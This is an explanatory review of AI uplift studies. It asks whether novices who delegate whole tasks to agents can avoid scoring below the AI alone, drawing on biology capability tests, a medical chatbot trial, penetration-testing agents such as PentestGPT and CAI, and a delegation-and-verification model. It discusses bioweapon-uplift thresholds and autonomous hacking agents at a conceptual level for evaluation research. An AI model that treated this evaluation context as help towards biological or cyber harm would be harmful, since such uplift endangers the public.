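# Can novices avoid underperforming the AI by delegating whole tasks to agents?

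## What is assisted underperformance, and what changes when a task is delegated?

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much an AI system improves people's performance on a task. Researchers let one group use the AI, limit another to the internet, give both the same work, and compare the results. Much of this research concerns fields such as biology and computer security, where the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. Much of it also recruits novices, people with little or no training in the task's field.

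When researchers test an AI alone on a task, it often scores higher than novices who do the same task with its help. This gap can be called assisted underperformance. Novices in these studies typically work with a chatbot, which answers messages and leaves the user to act on the answers. An agent is an AI that runs commands and tools itself, sees the results and continues until it judges the task done. If novices lose points while judging, running and combining a chatbot's answers, they might avoid the loss by delegating, which means giving an agent the goal and letting it carry out the whole task.

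### Why evaluators ask about novices

Causing serious harm through biology or hacking has mostly required skills that few people have. An AI that replaced the need for training would let more people cause such harm. AI companies address this concern in their safety frameworks, which set out when a model needs further checks or safeguards. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, compares six companies' frameworks and finds slight variations on one core threshold in all of them: whether a model gives people with little scientific training substantial help towards a biological weapon, beyond what other resources would give them.

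The differences between developers' definitions of a novice matter a little, because a result for one group need not hold for another. Anthropic's May 2025 definition describes people with a basic science or engineering background, funding and up to a year to spend. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, and Amazon counts anyone who is not an expert in the subject. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that information alone may not be enough, since a would-be attacker also needs a laboratory and materials. OpenAI makes the same point in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, but adds that these barriers are not absolute.

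Delegation doesn't fit neatly into these frameworks. Under OpenAI's wording of that date, a model reaches the "High" level if it helps novices create known threats. It can reach "Critical" by doing all the engineering work through connected tools and equipment, without human intervention. A novice who hands a task to an agent falls between these two descriptions, because the novice is getting help but the AI is doing the work.

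### Three scores and the share that people realise

In its taxonomy of biological safety evaluations, the Frontier Model Forum separates tests of the AI itself from controlled studies of people who use it. The tests of the AI include benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers can repeat on each new model. Nobody can detect assisted underperformance without both kinds of evidence, because it takes three scores:

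- the unassisted score, which people achieve with the internet only;
- the assisted score, which people achieve when they can use the AI;
- the model-alone score, which the AI achieves with no human taking part beyond the initial prompt.

Uplift is how much better people do with AI than with the internet alone, so it depends on the unassisted and assisted scores, not the model-alone score. The word has other uses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposal for common standards, notes that the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it only for harmful tasks, while OpenAI has applied it to gains of one model version over another, with no people involved.

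Assisted underperformance is an assisted score below the model-alone score on the same task. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found it on many of their biology tests, even though the AI had helped the novices a great deal. Uplift and underperformance are perfectly compatible, and a single number can hold both:

realised share = (assisted − unassisted) / (model-alone − unassisted)

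The denominator is the improvement people would get if they matched the AI, and the numerator is the improvement they actually got.

In an invented example, novices with the internet solve 5% of a set of tasks, novices with a chatbot solve 25%, and the AI alone solves 55%. The chatbot raises the novices' score fivefold, an uplift of 20 percentage points. Matching the AI would have been an uplift of 50 points, so the realised share is 20/50 = 40%, and the novices with the chatbot score 30 points below the AI alone.

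A share of zero means access to the AI added nothing, and a share of 100% means people did as well as the AI alone. The share can exceed 100% if people contribute something the AI lacks, and fall below zero if the AI misleads them. The share is useless when the AI alone scores about the same as unassisted people, because the denominator is then close to zero.

The share also shows why a better model may not increase uplift. Suppose a new model raises the model-alone score in the example from 55% to 85%. If novices still solve 25%, uplift is unchanged and the realised share drops to 20/80, or 25%. If they still realise 40% of the available uplift, their score rises to 37%. An evaluator cannot tell from the new model's benchmark result which of these will happen.

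The scores are hard to measure. The unassisted score, for example, depends on how evaluators define "internet only". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, cites Anthropic's choice of 2023-level online resources, which keeps AI out of the control group, but warns that participants can still use commercial AI tools after hours. If such cheating raised the unassisted score in the example from 5% to 10%, the measured uplift would shrink to 15 points and the realised share to 33%, even though the AI and assisted scores stayed the same.

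The model-alone score also depends on human work. Evaluators write the prompt and often build a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory, planning and checks. A novice at home doesn't have the evaluators' prompt and may not have their scaffold.

### One chart, made twice

Suppose a weather club volunteer who cannot program has a file of rainfall readings from forty gauges and wants a chart of average rainfall by month. Some rows appear twice, dates come in two formats, one gauge reports in inches, and missing readings are entered as −999.

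She first describes the file to a chatbot as well as she can, and it returns a short program to clean the data. She works out how to run it, gets an error message, and copies the message back into the conversation. The second version runs. It fixes the duplicates and the dates, but it averages in the −999 entries as if they were rainfall, because she did not know they were there and never mentioned them. She then asks for a second program to draw the chart. It uses a column name that the first program does not produce, so she gets another error and has to copy that back too. The chart she eventually gets shows negative rainfall for March, and she has to notice the error herself.

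She gives an agent the file and asks for the chart. The agent works in a loop, planning a step, running a command, and using the result to plan the next step. This pattern is usually called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. *CAI Fluency* (2025), a guide to a security tool built on ReAct, compares the agent's network connections to sensors and actuators. The agent can open the file and look at the columns before it writes anything, and it receives the error message when a program fails. If it prints the lowest value in the rainfall column, it will find −999 and can remove the rows containing it.

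| Job | With a chatbot | With an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describe the problem | She explains the file, and explains more each time something goes wrong | She sets the goal; the agent inspects the file |
| Judge each answer | She decides whether each program is right | The agent tests each program by running it |
| Run it | She does | The agent does |
| Report errors | She copies them into the conversation | The agent reads them directly |
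| Join the pieces | She makes the two programs fit together | The agent does |
| Grant access | She chooses what to paste | She chooses which files and tools the agent may use |
| Accept the result | She does | She does |

Verification is deciding whether an AI output is right, and integration is combining correct pieces into a finished result that works. In this example, the agent takes over integration, as well as running programs and reporting errors. It takes over verification less completely. The loop can catch a crash because the program leaves an error message, but a program that treats inches as millimetres runs without one, and unless the agent happens to check the units, the volunteer receives a neat but wrong chart. She still has to set the goal, grant access and accept the result, and errors can enter at each of those points.

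### From PentestGPT to CAI

Penetration testing tools have made the same move from chatbot to agent, publicly and within about three years. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. When Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) built *PentestGPT*, language models could only produce text, so a human tester had to carry out each operation the model proposed and report what happened. This cycle continued until the model solved the target or got stuck.

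In their first experiments, the testers were certified professionals told to add nothing of their own. They ran the model's commands even when they saw clear mistakes, and returned the output without comment. They still used some of their own skill, adjusting commands that were out of date for the installed tools and relying on their own knowledge to work graphical programs. GPT-4, the best of the three models they tried, completed 95 of the 182 sub-tasks but finished only 5 of the 13 targets. The most common cause of failure across the models was losing track of earlier findings. That integration failure was the models', since the testers had no say in how the pieces fitted together.

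In response, Deng and colleagues built PentestGPT, which moved part of the integration into software. One module kept a written tree of what had been done and what remained, another turned the next task into commands, which a person still ran, and a third condensed the output.

CAI, short for Cybersecurity AI, runs security tools itself. Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *CAI*, describe a cycle in which an agent reasons about the problem, uses a tool, receives the result and reasons again, until it finds nothing more to do or a person interrupts. They rank security tools by autonomy. PentestGPT is on the level where the AI plans and the person does everything else. CAI alone is on the top level, where the software also scans for weaknesses, exploits them and repairs them. This account comes from CAI's own developers, most of them at the Spanish company Alias Robotics.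 The first author, Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, had also co-written the PentestGPT paper.

The developers have not been quite consistent about how far the shift has gone. In 2025 they called fully autonomous security systems premature and reported that human judgement at strategic points improved success rates. But in *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence*, Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues (2026) described agents that work from end to end without human intervention, and presented CAI as removing PentestGPT's bottleneck, the human operator. They acknowledge in a footnote that PentestGPT itself had become an agent by January 2026. Other groups had been moving in the same direction. *AutoPentest* (2025) describes a tool whose user only watches the commands and can refuse an unsafe one.

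In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new versions of PentestGPT at the University of Virginia, outside the company. The new version solved all three of their practice machines. The old one solved one and completed about half the sub-tasks on the other two. In the new version, ordinary code does part of the verification. A fixed program accepts a finding as evidence only if it exactly matches a stretch of real command output.

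Lovelace and colleagues do not take this as proof that removing the person improves performance, because the two versions used different models, scaffolds and memory. Their human operator also ran whatever the old system proposed and returned all the results, without selecting or correcting anything, so a novice's errors of judgement cannot explain the old system's weaker performance.

### Two claims to test

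The hope that delegation will stop novices from underperforming the AI rests on two separate claims. The first is that delegation removes verification and integration errors, because the agent does the checking and combining that novices do badly. The second is that, without those errors, a high model-alone score translates into real uplift for novices. In the invented example, the assisted score would rise from 25% towards 55%, and uplift from 20 points towards 50.

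The claim about errors could hold while the claim about uplift fails. A novice might describe the goal so badly that the agent solves the wrong problem, or might not choose to delegate at all, or the task might require physical work in a laboratory. The claim about errors could also fail by itself, if the agent makes the same mistakes the novice would have made, but out of the novice's sight. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues already assert something close to the claim about uplift, that people with no security background who used CAI found significant bugs at rates comparable to experts'. Their published speed comparisons cannot support that, because they compare CAI, in its best configuration for each exercise, with the best human on that exercise. A test of the claim about uplift has to measure how novices perform when they use the agent.

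## Why do novices with a chatbot score below the model alone?

The most detailed evidence comes from a biology study by Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI testing company Scale AI or the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They recruited 57 people who reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had mostly studied subjects such as English, psychology and film. Over two months, these ten answered written and multiple-choice questions, using AI on one task and only the internet on the next. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python. They worked on longer coding problems, usually one each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to use AI or only the internet.

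The tasks came from eight sets, with time limits that ran from an hour and a half for most multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for the longest problem. Every half hour, participants wrote down their best answer so far and how confident they were in it. All the work took place on a computer, so the scores don't show what people could do with their hands. (In a laboratory trial that *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) discusses alongside this one, AI access did not significantly raise the share of novices who finished.)

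People in the AI condition could use several models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, after its release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They could put the same question to more than one model and compare the replies. About once an hour, they could also use Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report. With every tool, they read the output themselves and decided what to submit.

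Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, after statistical adjustment, or about three and a half times. The paper's abstract describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), which compares the odds of a right answer with and without AI.

The assisted novices outscored the internet-only novices on seven of the eight sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test (0.277 against 0.051). On that test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, they also outscored biology experts who had the internet but no AI (0.277 against 0.222 and 0.413 against 0.310), although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90.

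### How much of the AI's ability did they realise?

The AI alone often did better still. In the table, scores run from 0 to 1.

| Task set | Internet only | Novices with AI | AI alone | Realised share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.411 (average model) | 101% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | in a chart only | 0.253 | 0.492 (apparently the best model) | 51% at most |
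| LAB-Bench | in a chart only | 0.422 | 0.605 (apparently the best model) | 70% at most |
| Humanity's Last Exam | in a chart only | 0.278 | 0.107 (average), 0.211 (best) | over 100%, unless unassisted novices also beat the AI |

The paper's text gives all three scores only for the pathogen test. On that test, the realised share is (0.413 − 0.104) / (0.411 − 0.104), or 101%, so the novices gained about as much as they would have by matching the average model.

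For the molecular biology test and LAB-Bench, which covers practical skills in biology research, the assisted and model-alone scores are enough to set an upper limit on the realised share. When assisted people score below the AI, a higher unassisted score means a lower realised share, so the share is highest if the unassisted score is zero. That gives a limit of 0.253/0.492 = 51% for the molecular biology test and 0.422/0.605 = 70% for LAB-Bench. The true shares must be lower, because people get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. If novices without AI scored 0.104 on the molecular biology test, as they did on the pathogen test, the realised share would be 38%.

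The table mixes two kinds of model-alone score, which affects the comparison with novices. The pathogen test score is the average across models, while the scores for the molecular biology test and LAB-Bench seem to come from the best model on each. Scale AI's own summary of the study also says the best standalone model often beat the assisted novices. Unless all the models tied, the best one on the pathogen test scored above the 0.411 average, so the novices probably fell short of the best model there too.

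Comparing novices with either the best model or the average model is defensible. The best model's score shows what was available to them, but evaluators learn which model is best only after marking the answers. A novice choosing a model without that knowledge should expect a score closer to the average.

### How fair is the comparison?

The biggest weakness is the small sample. The ten participants without science backgrounds supplied all the data for the written and multiple-choice sets, and so for every row of the table. Each answered many questions, which helps, but ten people can share habits that another ten would not. Some participants across the study also had experience evaluating AI models or writing prompts, so they may have been better than most novices at using AI.

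The model-alone scores on these sets came from a single prompt per question, with no worked examples. The novices had hours, a web browser and several models. A model with tools and more time would probably have scored higher, in which case the study understates the gap. But the evaluators used prompts from standard testing software, which specified exactly what kind of answer to give, and a novice may not ask so clearly.

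The difference in resources may also explain the one clear win for the assisted novices. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, they scored 0.278 against 0.211 for the best model. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with an AI helps on open-ended questions. But the study used only 18 of these questions, with one participant on each, so the novices' score corresponds to five right answers and the best model's to about four. A few participants also discovered that questions from this set and from LAB-Bench were online in full, so the researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. They let LAB-Bench continue and asked participants not to look at the answers.

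Changes in the available models seem to matter less. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection, and only 11% of participants used it. There was no significant effect on the results.

The 13-hour problem, Long-Form Virology, is much harder to interpret. It was the only set on which AI access did not help. The assisted novices scored 0.534 and the internet-only novices 0.582, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that the AI had less to add because participants had to read the paper rather than search for information.

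The comparison with the AI alone is even less reliable on this problem. The models did not get the paper, though they had web access and consistently found suitable literature. Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and the researchers scored each refusal as zero, so the average partly reflects the models' safeguards. The instructions for participants also left out a requirement worth three of the ten marking criteria in the final part. The researchers marked people on the remaining seven but did not re-mark the AI's answers. The reported outcome is also inconsistent. The study's appendix counts Long-Form Virology as one of two sets on which assisted novices beat the average model, while the main text reports such results for the pathogen test and Humanity's Last Exam.

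None of these problems removes the gap on the molecular biology test, where the AI scored nearly twice as high as the novices. Neither leaked answers nor refusals obviously explain that gap.

### Three ways to lose points

A novice with a chatbot can fall short of the AI in three ways:

- Poor questions. The novice leaves out something the AI needs, or asks for the wrong thing, and never receives the answer that the AI would have given to a better prompt.
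- Rejecting right answers. The AI gives the right answer, but the novice doesn't believe it, doesn't notice it or prefers another one.
- Failing to assemble the pieces. The novice has correct parts, but integration goes wrong.

The list leaves out accepting a wrong answer because the AI alone would have submitted the same answer, so accepting it doesn't make the novice score below the AI. A novice who has the answer the AI would have given alone can score below the AI only by rejecting right answers, and above it only by correcting wrong ones.

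Poor prompts and failed assembly should have little effect on multiple-choice scores, because the novice can paste the complete question into the chatbot and has hardly anything to put together. In 80.5% of cases, participants asked an AI outright for the final answer at least once. A person who pasted every question into one model and copied its replies would have scored about the same as that model, without an agent. Some assisted novices scored well below that, so the most likely explanation is that they rejected right answers.

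The question format could magnify the harm from bad second-guessing. Many questions list between 4 and 10 statements and ask for all the true ones. Suppose a question has six statements and the AI judges each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. It gets the whole question right 53% of the time (0.9 to the sixth power). If a novice's second-guessing lowers the accuracy on each statement to 80%, the rate for the whole question drops to 26%. These numbers are invented, but they are close to the real scores on the molecular biology test, so a modest amount of bad second-guessing could halve a score.

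Participants reported verifying something the AI had told them in 83.1% of cases, and in 51.9% they expressed doubt about which model to believe when comparing answers. One participant found two models contradicting each other and had to consult outside sources to settle it. A novice in this position has to choose between two answers that both seem expert, without the knowledge needed to judge them well.

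An AI read the participants' notes and marked whether each behaviour appeared at least once, so those percentages don't show how often people checked or whether checking helped. They also aren't shares of people, because they fit a total of 77 (64 out of 77 is 83.1%) and the study had only 57 participants. Perhaps each person counts once for each task set.

The confidence ratings are stronger evidence that the novices judged their answers poorly. When assisted novices said they were 100% confident, they scored about 0.45 on average. Access to AI improved their judgement somewhat, since novices without it scored about 0.35 at the same stated confidence.

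Zhang and colleagues also write that novices who deferred more to the AI did better, but they give no statistic for this. This is what we would expect if novices lost points mainly by rejecting right answers. Even a strong correlation could have another explanation, though, since people may defer more readily on questions that are easy for the models.

Some of the checking probably did help, though the net effect could differ from one set to another. The assisted novices' scores rose over time on most of the sets, which would be surprising if the hours of checking mostly did harm, although some of the rise may just be people finishing their work. Their notes also mentioned correcting a major error more often than the notes of people without AI, by an estimated 37 percentage points, with a very wide interval of 6 to 67.

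Refusals by the models are a less likely cause, since participants' notes showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards in 89.6% of cases. Low effort is harder to rule out. Most of the people who did the written tasks were hourly staff with no bonus for right answers. The researchers mention that this gave them less reason to cheat, but it also gave them less reason to spend another hour on a hard question.

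The study measured the overall gap and the novices' poor sense of when they were right, but it did not measure the three losses separately. The platform logged the participants' conversations with the chatbots, but the paper does not report how often those conversations contained the right answer. Without that number, we can't tell how many points the novices lost by asking badly and how many by rejecting correct answers. Failure to assemble the pieces should show up mainly on the long coding problems, where the evidence is limited. On one of them, the assisted novices scored 0.778 against 0.167 for the internet-only group, and on another both groups scored zero.

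### A medical trial that looked inside the conversations

Researchers led by Andrew Bean and Adam Mahdi at the University of Oxford measured what the AI told people. Their trial had 1,298 participants in the UK, according to Nature Asia's press release *Medicine* (2026). The researchers gave participants medical scenarios and asked what condition might be present and what to do about it, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever resources they would normally use, such as a search engine.

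The participants were members of the public, and the researchers did not select them for any level of training. The chatbots were older than those in the biology study. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* also reports the control group's scores.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with their usual resources | 47% | about 43% |
| People with a chatbot | 34.5% at most | 44.2% at most |
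| Chatbot alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Realised share | −26% or lower | close to zero |

People with a chatbot were significantly worse at identifying the condition than people without one, scoring 34.5% against 47%. The chatbots alone scored 94.9%, so the realised share of the possible gain was (34.5 − 47) / (94.9 − 47), or −26%. Chatbots made almost no difference to people's choice of action, where there was less to gain because the chatbots alone scored only 56.3%.

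The researchers also went through the conversations, and found that the chatbots had named at least one relevant condition in 65 to 73% of cases, as heise online reports. This makes it possible to split the gap roughly in two:

- The chatbots alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, but in conversation with the participants they did so only 65 to 73% of the time. That is a loss of about 22 to 30 percentage points before anyone had to judge an answer.
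- The participants then named a relevant condition at most 34.5% of the time. Another 30 to 39 points or more disappeared between the chatbot's messages and the participants' final answers.

More than half of the loss therefore came after the chatbot had given a right answer. This split is approximate, because the figures come from three different chatbots and because a chatbot can name a condition without recommending it. If it lists five possibilities and one is right, a person who picks another has not exactly rejected the AI's advice. Similarly, the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that replies often mixed good and bad information, and that people struggled to tell them apart.

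The researchers also read 30 of the conversations closely and found that participants often gave the chatbots incomplete or wrong details, and that the chatbots sometimes gave misleading replies. Small changes in wording could produce very different answers, so a person who described the symptoms adequately might still have received a worse answer than the researchers did.

According to heise online, Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg, considers it somewhat misleading to say the chatbots performed "alone", because people with expertise and experience of language models had probably written the prompts for those tests. The participants did not have that help. Delegation would not automatically close the gap, because a novice would still have to describe the symptoms. An agent could ask more questions, but it cannot examine a patient.

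This may be why the biology study's novices did better than the medical trial's. They could paste in a complete written question that already had the relevant facts in the right form. The medical trial's participants had a story about a person, had to decide which details mattered, and often passed on only some of them. Those participants also used weaker models, and their control group already got 47% right, rather than 5 or 10%.

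People with some training in the field seem to get more out of a chatbot. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 medical students, those with a chatbot chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. On one case, no student in the control group found the correct diagnosis, but 85.3% of those with a chatbot did. The students with a chatbot were therefore probably accepting its suggestion more than checking it against what they already knew. Their medical training may have helped them describe the case well or recognise a plausible answer.

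### The pattern before chatbots

People working with an AI were doing worse than the AI alone well before these trials. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that each measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The experiments came from papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, which was seven months after the release of ChatGPT. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation.

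Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Novices using a strong model are almost by definition in the second situation.

Two tasks from one of the pooled studies show the difference. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%, a realised share of 78%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. The experiments did not test this hypothesis directly, but it would explain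 why checking did not bring the novices in the biology study up to the AI's level.

The review also casts doubt on an obvious remedy, giving people more help in judging the AI. Experiments in which the AI explained its answers or stated its confidence did not have significantly different results from those in which it didn't. However, there was a lot of unexplained variation between experiments, and about 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.19), but the estimate is too uncertain to establish a gain. Chatbots have since made tasks like these far more common.

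The newer trials partly fit the older pattern. In the medical trial, members of the public with a chatbot scored far below the chatbot alone, as did assisted novices on the molecular biology test and LAB-Bench. But on the pathogen test and Humanity's Last Exam, assisted novices at least matched the average model, even though unassisted novices scored far below it on the pathogen test.

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. On average, the combination in those three did better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.22), but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could easily be negative. Handing over the whole task corresponds to the AI-alone condition in these experiments, except that the researchers,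 not the participants, gave the AI its task.

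## When does handing over the whole task beat checking each answer?

Whether a novice who checks an AI's answers does better or worse than the AI depends on how often they catch its mistakes, how often they reject its correct answers, and how good their replacements are. A short formula, drawn mostly from a model of people who use AI at work, can combine these factors.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, describe a worker who can do a task by hand or give it to an AI. After delegating, the worker can check the result, and on finding a mistake does the task again by hand. The chance that the task ends up right is

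success = (1 − d)·p_w + d·p_a + d·(1 − p_a)·φ·p_w

- d is the share of the work that the person delegates, from 0 to 1;
- p_w is the chance that the person succeeds working alone;
- p_a is the chance that the AI succeeds working alone;
- φ is the chance that checking catches an error, when the AI has made one.

The terms cover the three ways to succeed: the person does the task correctly, the AI does it correctly, or the AI gets it wrong and the person notices and redoes it correctly. For a set of similar tasks, p_w is the person's unassisted score and p_a is the model's score alone.

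Suppose the person succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Delegating everything without checking gives a 65% success rate. If the person catches half of the AI's errors and redoes those tasks, success rises to 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 78%, which is better than either alone.

### Why a rational worker may delegate too much

Checking takes effort, so people may not bother. Huang and colleagues assume that the worker weighs the chance of success against the effort, and ask what a perfectly rational worker would do.

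In the paper's main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 points more to the worker than failure, and doing the task by hand takes up to 5 points of effort, less for faster workers. A worker who would spend 2.5 points of effort loses an expected 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 points by delegating without checking but saves 2.5, so the worker delegates. For the employer, success is worth 26 points more than failure, and the worker's effort counts at only 30%. The employer therefore loses an expected 2.6 points, saves 0.75, and is worse off.

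The same worker may not find checking worthwhile. With these numbers, it is worthwhile only for someone who could catch more than about a quarter of the AI's errors at full effort. Anyone who would catch fewer does best, in their own judgment, to accept whatever the AI produces.

More generally, workers sort themselves into three groups:

- People who are fast at the task but poor at checking do it by hand.
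- People who are slow at the task and poor at checking delegate without checking.
- People who are good enough at checking delegate and check.

Workers delegate either everything or nothing because their payoff is a straight line in d, the share of work delegated. If delegating a little is worth it, delegating everything is worth more. A tiny difference in ability can therefore move someone from doing all the work to doing none of it. Huang and colleagues also test a version that penalizes delegation more heavily as its share grows. Some workers then delegate part of the work, but the broad pattern remains.

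A better AI can make the results worse. In the example, poor checkers work by hand if they would give up less than 1.4 points to avoid the effort. If the AI improves from 65% to 70%, that threshold falls to 14 × 0.05 = 0.7 points. Poor checkers who would give up between 0.7 and 1.4 points now switch to unchecked delegation, and their success rate falls from 75% to 70%. Overestimating the AI has a similar effect, and so does a shortage of time, which can rule out both careful checking and doing the task by hand.

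Not all of this applies to novices. Over-delegation hurts in the example because the worker is better than the AI. A novice who succeeds 5% of the time gains a lot by delegating to an AI that succeeds 60% of the time. The proofs also assume that the task was worth doing by hand before AI was available. With the example's payoffs, that requires a success rate of at least 43% even without counting effort, so the proofs don't cover this novice. The success formula still holds, because it only adds up the ways of succeeding.

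### Adding the right answers that people reject

The formula assumes that people never reject a correct answer, so in it checking can only help. This gap matters a lot for novices.

Huang and colleagues applied their model to Collab-CXR, a dataset of clinicians diagnosing X-rays with and without AI. For one clinician with 38 usable cases, the clinician alone was fully right 44.7% of the time, the AI alone 36.8%, and the clinician with AI 39.5%. Under their model, these rates imply that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. But the researchers first removed the cases in which a clinician seemed to have overridden a right AI answer, because their model cannot represent them.

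The paper describes cases where clinicians overrode a correct AI answer as only 4.9% of all cases. But the AI was right in little more than a third of one clinician's cases. If that was typical, clinicians overrode roughly one in eight of its correct answers.

A single extra term fills the gap. It is an addition to Huang and colleagues' model, not something they propose. Let r be the chance that the person rejects a right AI answer and redoes the work. With everything delegated (d = 1), the formula becomes

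success = p_a·(1 − r) + p_a·r·p_w + (1 − p_a)·φ·p_w

The person now keeps some of the AI's right answers and throws out others, replacing a thrown-out answer correctly with probability p_w. The last term is unchanged. The table applies this to an AI that is right 60% of the time. All the numbers are invented.

| Person | Succeeds alone | Treatment of the AI's answers | r | φ | Final success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
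| Novice | 0.05 | Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Novice | 0.05 | Checks perfectly | 0 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Novice | 0.05 | Rejects half, regardless of whether they are right | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.325 |
| Expert | 0.80 | Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Expert | 0.80 | Checks well | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

Perfect checking gains the novice only two points, because a novice who spots an error usually can't fix it. Rejecting answers at random loses more than 27 points and gives a realised share of (0.325 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05), or 50%. This is an ordinary case of assisted underperformance, and it requires only that the novice can't tell right answers from wrong ones and doesn't know it.

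The expert scores 21 points higher by checking answers than by accepting them all. But the expert would have scored 0.80 without the AI, so nearly all of that gain comes from the expert's own ability.

When is checking better than accepting everything? Accepting everything gives p_a. Subtracting this from the formula leaves a gain and a loss:

- gain = (1 − p_a)·φ·p_w, when the AI is wrong, the person notices and the person's own answer is right;
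- loss = p_a·r·(1 − p_w), when the AI is right, the person rejects its answer and the person's own answer is wrong.

Checking pays when the gain exceeds the loss, which rearranges to

φ / r > p_a·(1 − p_w) / ((1 − p_a)·p_w)

The left side measures how well the person can tell wrong answers from right ones. The right side is the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's. For the novice, it is (0.6 × 0.95) / (0.4 × 0.05) = 28.5, so for checking to beat delegating, the novice must be more than 28.5 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. Even a novice who catches every error has to reject fewer than 1 in 28 of the right answers. The expert in the table has a ratio of 7, well above the expert's threshold of (0.6 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.8) = 0.375.

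If φ and r are equal, the person is rejecting answers at random, and the condition reduces to p_w > p_a. Checking then helps only people who are better than the AI. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' review, where adding a person tended to help only if the person was better than the AI.

The threshold also rises quickly as the AI improves. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the novice needs a ratio of 171. The expert in the table should keep checking until the AI is right about 97% of the time.

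### How well do people tell right answers from wrong ones?

Studies of ordinary tasks give a rough idea of the ratio φ/r, which seems low. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw a language model's answers with no indication of its uncertainty checked right answers about as much as wrong ones. When the interface marked uncertainty about individual relations within an answer, they searched the web about twice as often for wrong answers as for right ones (means of 0.339 and 0.157). Searching isn't the same as rejecting, but if rejections followed the same pattern, φ/r would be about 2. That is enough for someone almost as good as the AI, but far below 28.5.

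Chatbots usually explain their answers, which makes errors harder to catch. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. The researchers had made about 30% of the facts wrong on purpose. People who saw an AI-written explanation accepted more answers and caught fewer errors. People who saw the three most relevant paragraphs of the article judged about as well as those who had the whole text, and were faster. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) also found that people judged more answers correct when they saw the model's reasoning or explanations.

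This kind of persuasion harms experts, but it can raise a novice's score because it lowers r as well as φ. If the novice in the table became more trusting and rejected only a quarter of all answers, still at random, success would rise from 0.325 to 0.46.

The extended formula understates how well novices can do by checking, because it assumes that someone who rejects an answer then does the work unaided. A novice with a chatbot can ask again or try another model. If the replacement is right with probability q, then q takes the place of p_w in the condition. If q is 0.6, the same as the AI's first attempt, the threshold falls from 28.5 to 1, and even slight skill at spotting errors helps. But q is probably below 0.6 on the questions that the AI got wrong, since a model that fails once is likely to fail again.

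### Errors add up over long tasks

Handing over the whole task removes the novice's r, because the novice no longer judges each answer. The AI's own errors remain, and they add up on long tasks.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, an agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. The agent succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95^20). To succeed 95% of the time, it would have to get about 99.7% of steps right, which is about one error in 390 steps.

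An agent that catches and repairs half of its errors gets 97.5% of steps right, which raises its success rate on the whole task to 60%. Half is plausible if about half of the errors leave a trace, such as a crash or an error message. But an agent can also break correct steps while checking them. If it breaks 1% of them, its success rate falls to about 50%.

Errors also compound when a novice supervises every step. If the novice catches no errors and replaces just 2% of the right steps with wrong ones, the success rate drops from 36% to 24%. The longer the task, the more likely an unreliable supervisor is to ruin it.

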